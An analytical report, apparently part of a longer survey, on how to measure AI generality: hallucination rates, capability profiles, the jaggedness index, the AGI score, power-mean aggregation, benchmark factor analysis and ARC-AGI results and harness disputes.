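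The gap also appears in research. In one exercise, Anthropic had scientists use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Of 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But Anthropic also found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It tended to overrate minor variations on existing work, so someone else still needs to judge which of its ideas are new.

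The other part of the case is practical, because people have to check every answer if the wrong ones aren't flagged. Suppose a researcher takes 10 minutes to find a fact and 4 to check one. For 100 questions like those in AA-Omniscience, Opus would give about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones and leave 18 blank. Checking the 82 answers would take 328 minutes and finding the 35 missing facts another 350, or 678 in total. Finding all 100 facts by hand would take 1,000 minutes. If Opus had the same knowledge but flagged every wrong answer, the researcher could skip the checking and finish in 350.

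People who don't check AI output can lose money. Voss reports that Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review because the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

This argument is weaker if people also invent facts. As Chen and colleagues argue, people have false memories too, and most of the human raters who saw the question about an invented event in Humanity's First Exam were fooled by it. The rate at which models invent facts should therefore be compared with the rate for experts, but AA-Omniscience has no human scores.

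A tax lawyer who took the whole test might answer most of the tax questions and leave nearly everything else blank, for an accuracy of perhaps 2% and very few wrong answers. Opus would answer about 30 times as many questions correctly but be much worse at recognizing what it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Argon, which has a hallucination rate of 4%, might know more than the lawyer and be just as cautious. Until experts take the test, the broad claim that AI hallucinates more than they do isn't worth much, and even then the answer may differ between models.

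A system can also be sound even if the model inside it isn't. A proof checker such as Lean rejects invented steps, so only correct proofs pass. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence allows for such systems because it compares AI with large organizations, which also rely on checks. A good newspaper, for example, prints fewer false statements than its reporters write, because editors check their copy.

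A good checker can greatly reduce the share of wrong answers that reach the user. If it catches 95% of Opus's wrong answers and wrongly rejects 2% of its right ones, then for every 100 questions the user receives about 64 right answers and fewer than one wrong one. The error rate among delivered answers falls from about 21% to 1.3%. But the checker has to be reasonably independent of the model. A legal database can check a court citation, but nothing comparable exists for judging whether a research idea is new.

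Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether knowing one's own limits is a separate cognitive domain or part of competence in every domain. If it is separate, a system could fail at it and still satisfy Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Otherwise, the failure makes the system less competent in every domain. The second view is closer to how people judge professionals. They consider a doctor who never admits doubt a worse doctor, not a good doctor who is weak in a separate subject.

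Even on that view, persistent hallucination defeats only some claims of superintelligence.

| Claim | Model alone | System with search and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Peak: it has done what no person could | Not defeated | Not defeated |
| Average: it does better than experts overall | Defeated only if experts score higher once wrong answers carry a realistic penalty | The same, but search and checks make this less likely |
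| Floor: it hardly ever does worse than an expert | Defeated wherever it invents facts more often than experts would | Defeated only where too many false statements get past the checks |

On current numbers, the floor claim is hardest to defend for models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra when they answer from memory. The same objection is much weaker for Argon because of its low hallucination rate, but Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so anyone who calls it superhuman has to defend how much it knows instead.

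## Mapping strengths and weaknesses across domains

Claude Opus 5.5 knows more facts than Gemini 4 Argon but guesses far more often when it doesn't know, so neither model is simply better at answering questions. Similar trade-offs occur between many other abilities, but averaging all the results into one score hides them. A capability profile shows them by scoring each domain separately, usually relative to human performance. To build one, a tester chooses the domains, tests the system in each, and finds out how people do on the same tests.

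### Choosing the domains

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of domain that a profile can use.

| Kind of domain | Examples | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Memory, reasoning | Psychologists already have lists of about ten to twenty | It is unclear how well the scores predict a model's performance at real work |
| Practical skills | Writing, coding | Buyers understand them, and many benchmarks exist | Full lists are very long, and short ones are partly arbitrary |
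| Uses | The tasks people actually give to AI | Relevant to economic policy | The mix keeps changing, and the data lag behind it |

The US government's O*NET database has 232 work activities, and the European Commission's ESCO has about 14,000 skills, so a profile based on either list has to leave out most of the entries. Cognitive abilities are the natural choice for assessing a claim about AGI, because the claim is about how broad a system's cognitive abilities are, but a warehouse manager would learn more from a profile based on the warehouse's own tasks.

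The scores then need a common scale, because the same percentage means different things on different tests. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), lists four results for GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), 72.6% on operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0), 59.3% on complex professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam) and 41.4% on office workflows (AutomationBench). 吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when rules are clear and answers can be checked, but often fails in messier work. That is plausible, but these percentages can't establish it without human scores for comparison. If typical office workers scored 30% on AutomationBench, for example, Astra's 41.4% would be a strength.

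### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework based on cognitive abilities. It has eight basic faculties and two that combine several of the others: problem solving and social cognition. The examples in this table are invented.

| Faculty | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Perception | Count the mugs in a photograph |
| Generation | Speak a sentence clearly, or click the right button |
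| Attention | Follow one speaker in a noisy recording |
| Learning | Pick up the rules of a new card game from a few rounds |
| Memory | Recall next week what a customer asked for today |
| Reasoning | Decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises |
| Metacognition | Predict which of one's own answers are wrong |
| Executive functions | Plan a trip, and change the plan when a train is cancelled |
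| Problem solving | Work out why a car won't start |
| Social cognition | Notice that a polite email is really a complaint |

The evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and each isolate one faculty as far as possible. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. In the second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. In the third, the testers calculate what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

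The paper illustrates the result with three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, and the second is above the median on all ten. The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, so it matches almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. The chart shows this third system above the best person in the sample, which is a stricter condition than the 99th percentile used in the text. Burnell and colleagues prefer the percentile because the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate.

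Estimating a system's percentile among humans requires a large sample of people. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from the top 1% of the population, so beating all 100 would be weak evidence of reaching the 99th percentile. The median is easier to locate, but if a system outperforms 52% of a sample of 400, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the system could still be below the median.

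Nobody can fill in the whole profile yet, because good tests are missing for much of it. Burnell and colleagues identify the largest gaps in five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these. The framework also assumes that a model's faculties affect its practical work, much as a person who can't plan will struggle with long projects. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

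### A single number for unevenness

A profile with ten or twenty scores is hard to compare with another, so Morris and colleagues also propose a jaggedness index, *J*. It begins by measuring how far the system is from the human average on each task, in human standard deviations. If the system scores *x* and people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, then

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A model that multiplies large numbers might be thousands of standard deviations above people, and this one task would swamp all the others. The index therefore clips every *z* at a limit *C*, such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. With *N* tasks, clipped scores *z′* and an average clipped score *m*, the index is their standard deviation:

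*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z′* − *m*)²].

A system that outperforms people by the same margin on every task has a *J* of 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin on every task. *J* therefore measures unevenness, not quality, and is only useful alongside the average. Because *J* is measured relative to people, a system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as perfectly smooth.

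The paper's worked example uses two of Google's older models and two tests. AIME is an American mathematics competition scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME *z* | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
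| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 *z* | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the average is halfway between the two scores, so *J* is half the gap between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *J* is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. The newer model is better on both tests, and its scores are closer together.

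Morris and colleagues present these numbers only to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two benchmarks. The numbers are still worth checking because the same problems would affect a real index.

AIME is nearly saturated. Its maximum score corresponds to a *z* of (15 − 6.24)/3.5, or 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most another half a standard deviation in mathematics, however much it improved. If a harder test had shown mathematics improving by as much as visual reasoning did, about 1.5 standard deviations, the gap between the two scores would have stayed the same. *J* would also have stayed the same without clipping, but clipping the scores at 3 would have lowered it to 1.26. A falling *J* can therefore mean that a model's weaker domains are catching up, or only that its stronger ones have passed the highest score that can be recorded. A system with perfect scores on both tests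 would have a *J* of 0.47, although neither test had revealed any weakness.

Two tasks are also far too few. If both models scored two standard deviations below people on a third test, *J* would rise from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one instead of falling. A developer could choose tests that make almost any model look smoother than its predecessor.

The human averages also come from very different groups. AIME is for top scorers in earlier competitions, according to Asia Maths Alliance's *amc result*, while workers recruited online did the visual puzzles. Most ordinary adults could solve few AIME problems. Compared with them, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and *J* would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

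The standard deviation for the visual puzzles, 22.8%, has a subtler problem. It comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) and measures how much the share of people who solved each puzzle varied across 400 puzzles. But a *z*-score should be calculated from how much scores varied from person to person.

Morris and colleagues equate Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of −1.02 with roughly the bottom 16% of human performance. But 16.7% of LeGris and colleagues' participants solved none of the puzzles they tried, and a model that solved 41% outperformed them and everyone who solved only one or two out of five. We can't determine the model's real position from these data because each person was asked to do only five puzzles, and luck has a large effect on so short a test. A proper profile needs enough tasks per person to separate skill from luck.

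### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, goes further by turning a system's whole profile of abilities into a percentage. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with 32 others, including Gary Marcus. A score of 100% means AGI, which they define as mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and the others took their domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading model of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of data showing which test results tend to go together. The theory has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the AGI score with a standard list of 16 broad abilities and notes that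 the score leaves out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors.

Each of the ten remaining domains is worth 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
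| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 also scored zero. This domain covers the ability to retain new information. A tester might tell the system a story or a phone number, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask about the story or number in a new session with external tools switched off.

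A system can have an ability and still score zero on it, because many points depend on passing a threshold. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clocks. A system with 79% on clocks and 100% on the other four gets no points. Similarly, a system earns two points for perception if it is proficient at one of five tasks and four points if it is proficient at all five, so progress from one task to four adds no points.

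Avoiding hallucination is worth 4 of the 100 points, as part of long-term memory retrieval. To earn them, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA's short factual questions, without search. Neither model earned any of these points. The scoring treats hallucination as a small, separate weakness, so a system that constantly invented facts but was perfect at everything else would score 96%, short of the 100% this definition requires for AGI. A system that answered "I don't know" to every question would pass the SimpleQA threshold, although the researchers say that passing a dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient.

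The project page of *A Definition of AGI* lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the score is based on published task descriptions instead of a fixed dataset. But graders may disagree, so a new total would be hard to compare with the old ones unless the grader also published the individual results.

### Disputes about the score

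The researchers acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 52% if long-term memory storage counted double instead. The weights within domains are also debatable, since moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, the same as planning.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but uses very different weights. It gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability and splits the other half between four kinds of reasoning. The maximum score would therefore be 50% for both a chatbot without a body and a robot that couldn't reason.

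*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the underlying theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI to describe people, from the decisions made in applying it to machines. Decisions about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as passing are recent and discretionary, so whoever makes them should disclose them. The theory's long history lends the score some credibility, but it doesn't justify those newer decisions.

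Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind criticize existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI, including *A Definition of AGI*, for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own framework has ten faculties, with metacognition and attention listed separately. They don't count speed as a faculty, because it also depends on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it across all ten. However, *A Definition of AGI* reports scores for two models, while DeepMind's profiles are still hypothetical.

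Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves raise the most serious criticism of the total, which is that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the full profile along with the total.

### Averages that penalize weak domains

Another response is to change how the scores are combined. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets great strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages. For *n* domain scores *s*, the generalized mean is

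*M*ₚ = [(1/*n*) Σ*s*ᵖ]^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* controls how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* decreases without limit, it approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth.

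| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (9 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 10 | 0.82 |
| Geometric | (0.9⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) | 0.72 |
| Harmonic | 10 / (9/0.9 + 1/0.1) | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | | 0.10 |

In the harmonic mean, the one weak domain adds as much to the denominator as the nine strong ones together.

Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of picking a single exponent. On a chart with *p* along the bottom, this average is the area under the curve divided by its width. The system in the example would score about 0.70. On slightly different domain scores, which give GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, Fourati's measure is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

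The low scores are mostly due to the zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. It would be 31% with one thousandth and 8% with one billionth. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory precisely enough to justify any of these values. The combined measure is less sensitive to this choice, but it would still rise from 24% to about 29% with one thousandth.

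The combined measure is much more sensitive to whether the system has a zero. Fourati considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the combined measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. This would be reasonable if a little memory made the whole system far more useful. But because the scores depend on thresholds, some of the jump could come from the system narrowly passing several memory tests it had narrowly failed before.

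Fourati also applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, where it is harder to justify. GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% on one of them, MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. That score alone lowers the model's harmonic mean from 28% to about 11%. But GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME, so it was not weak at mathematics by human standards. A low score reduces the harmonic mean by the same amount whether it reflects a gap in ability or a test that almost everyone fails. Scores should therefore be measured relative to human performance before they are combined this way.

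Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. Those scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to the 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human cognitive ability are different quantities. Scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the 58%.

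### Whether tools can make up for a weak domain

A strict average makes sense only if a weakness limits what the system can do in practice. A model with a poor memory can save notes to a file or search a database, much as a forgetful person can keep a diary.

*A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to put everything the model needs to remember into its input each time, which the researchers argue is inefficient and breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks. Another is to use a search engine to compensate for unreliable recall. A search can find a published fact, but it doesn't give the model a lasting memory of its own experiences. On this view, tests should switch tools off, or the results will make the system look more general than it is.

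Burnell and colleagues prefer to test an AI system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and people use the whole system anyway. But they acknowledge that a history test with internet access measures searching rather than remembering.

The software around a model can greatly affect its score. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself. The paper argues that the lower score is closer to the model's ability and the higher one to that of a complete, optimized system. That is a fair reading, but the standard harness is software too, and it discards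 reasoning the model has already done. An agent can't take this kind of test without a harness, so a profile should always name the one the tester used.

How much a weak domain matters also depends on how many domains a typical job needs. Suppose that, for the system that scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth, each score is its chance of correctly doing the part of a job in that domain. Suppose also that failures are independent, that a job succeeds only if every part does, and that jobs draw on all domains equally often.

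| Domains each job needs | Success rate | Success rate if a tool raises the weak domain to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | 90% |
| Two | 67% | 81% |
| All ten | 4% | 35% |

The choice of average should depend on the work, because no formula is right for every user. The arithmetic mean is exactly right for jobs that need one domain each, since the user can give the tenth kind of job to someone else. If each job needs all ten domains, even the harmonic mean of 0.50 is far too high.

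A tool should count towards the profile only to the extent that it works in practice. Suppose an agent keeps notes to make up for its lack of memory. If it writes down 90% of what will matter later and finds the right note 90% of the time, it can recall 81% of what matters. This might be enough for a customer's preferences but not for a patient's allergies. A tester can measure this recall by giving the agent information on Monday and a task that depends on it on Friday, with and without the notes. Publishing both results would show how large the weakness is and how much the notes compensate for it.

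## Testing whether scores predict performance on new tasks

A profile covers only tested tasks, which may not include a buyer's next job. If a system's ability is general, its results on some tasks should predict its results on others, including tasks its developers never trained it for. A tester can check this by setting aside one test's scores, predicting them from the other tests, and comparing the predictions with the real scores.

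The usual measure of success is *R*². It is 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to that of a naive guess, which gives every model the average score. Suppose four models score 40, 50, 70 and 80 on the hidden test. Guessing 60 for all of them gives a total squared error of 1,000. Predictions of 45, 55, 65 and 75 are each off by 5, for a total of 100, so *R*² is 0.9. *R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than the naive guess.

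### One number behind most scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Language models show a similar pattern. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

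Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) would score 23%, GPT-4o (1.77) would score 33%, and GPT-5 at high effort (2.65) would score 88%.

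The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The average *R*² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, so one number per model reproduces most of the variation. But the researchers calculated *R*² on the same scores they used to fit the formula, and summarizing known results is easier than predicting new ones.

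Ho and colleagues ran a harder check using METR's time horizons. They fitted a relationship between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. *R*² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when they predicted from GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. The median *R*² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than the naive guess, although METR's tasks are also mostly about software. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

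This is decent evidence of a shared ability, but release dates could explain much of it. Newer models do better at almost everything, so any two measures that rise over time will predict each other to some extent. A useful control would be to predict horizons from release dates alone, then see how much the capability number improves the prediction. The check also excludes the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's audit, none of which had a METR horizon, so the formula may not hold for them.

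### What the main factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further patterns. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats the search on the remaining variation. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The equivalent figure for people is typically 40 to 60%.

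The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The remaining components look like noise. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

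"About half" is a rough figure because many benchmark scores were missing. Epoch AI filled in each one from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more uniform than they are. Other studies have found different structures. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover enough of the relevant abilities.

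Even a very strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's analysis calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. But on a task that no developer had worked on, a high overall score would help predict performance in the deep world and be nearly worthless in the contingent one. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

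Neither explanation implies that any one model is evenly capable. Here are three invented models.

| Model | Proofs | Facts | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Medium | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Large | 90% | 80% | 15% |

Every pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the variation between models. Yet the large model proves 90% of the theorems and miscounts 85% of the pictures. A factor describes how models differ, so a weakness they all share doesn't show up in it.

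The formula of Ho and colleagues would treat this shared weakness as a property of the test. It would give counting a high difficulty, as if it were an advanced subject, and the large model's 15% would match the formula's prediction perfectly. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that tasks which are trivial for people but hard for models don't fit on a single difficulty scale, and tries four skill axes instead.

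The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number, which is useful for tracking progress after individual tests saturate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability, because the spacing depends on the statistical model. Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores on each benchmark. These scores are more informative for a buyer because they show where a model with a high index is still likely to fail.

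### Predicting individual questions

A buyer usually wants to know whether a system will handle a particular request, which can't be determined from a benchmark average. One approach is to plot a single system's success against task difficulty. In a 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used such curves to separate capability from generality. A system is capable if it solves difficult tasks, and general if it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty.

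If *ψ*(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, capability is the area under the curve, ∫*ψ*(*h*)d*h*. The spread measures how gradually success falls off:

spread² = 2∫*hψ*(*h*)d*h* − capability².

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. These three invented systems face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
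| Falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

All three succeed half the time on average, but only the first is easy to predict. Unlike a common factor, the measure can describe one model without comparing it to others. It also gives each level of difficulty equal weight, however rare its tasks are, so Bhatia's puzzle-solving model would get a lower generality score for failing the rare boards that are one move from the solution.

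How general a model looks depends heavily on whether difficulty is measured by the share of people who fail a task or the share of models that do. People find counting mugs easy and proving theorems hard, so on a human scale, a model that can prove theorems but can't count mugs has successes and failures scattered across a wide range of difficulty. If difficulty is based on model failures instead, counting may rank as harder than proving, and the same model looks general. A claim about AGI therefore needs a difficulty scale that doesn't come from the models being tested.

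Zhou and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines difficulty by what a question demands, using 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric. A question about whether a lease allows subletting might get 3 for verbal comprehension, 2 for logical reasoning and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An additional rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

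The tester then records which questions a model gets right. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from the ratings and results to estimate the chance that the model will correctly answer a question it has not tried.

The experiments covered 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. Predictions based on the demand ratings were more accurate than those based on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Unfamiliar benchmarks are the right test, because an assessor can do well on familiar ones by learning which of them a model does badly on. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that the ratings-based predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive that is depends on the model's success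 rate. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, an assessor that always predicts success is right 80% of the time.

Ratings like these may also miss what makes today's best models fail. In Humanity's First Exam, models often solved three versions of a task in every run and failed the fourth. All four would probably get nearly the same ratings and the same predicted chance of success. Demand scales can help a company estimate how often a model will fail at a kind of work, but they can't yet identify which requests will cause failures like these.

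### Tests of learning something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks scores on familiar skills are the wrong evidence of general capability, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If two beginners reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

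Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests and defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 show pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, at least two people found the solution within two attempts. This makes the puzzles fair, but a typical person might not solve them all.

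*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which is not bound by the contest's hardware limits, reached 95.8%.

Part of this rise comes from work specific to the puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model, four graphics processors and no internet access. Several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small is of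 little use for general work, so a respectable score doesn't by itself show broad ability.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so a system that wins by trying everything loses points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, in the spring. By November, several models scored close to 100% in favourable setups.

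ARC Prize's *Results* page also allows a direct test of whether one score predicts another.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Sonnet and Inkling are two points apart on the first test, ARC-AGI-2, and 70 points apart on the second. If a single number could measure general capability, two models that close on one benchmark should also be close on the next. The list doesn't specify the harness used for each score, so some of the gap may come from the software around the models. Even so, a buyer who had only the ARC-AGI-2 scores would have had little warning of the 70-point gap.

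The human baseline also needs careful reading because it leaves out people who gave up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. In its better setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

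By this measure, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, and kept its notes from move to move. But counting actions measures only the experience gained inside the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, and outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra's training included. The low spring scores are better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than the high November scores, because developers had eight months in between to prepare their systems.

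Astra was much less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people to complete more than 1,000 games at the rates ARC Prize paid its human participants, which were about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### The dispute over harness settings

The favourable setups are controversial. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations.

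| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points in the first column and trails it in the second.

The adapter followed a complaint from OpenAI. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

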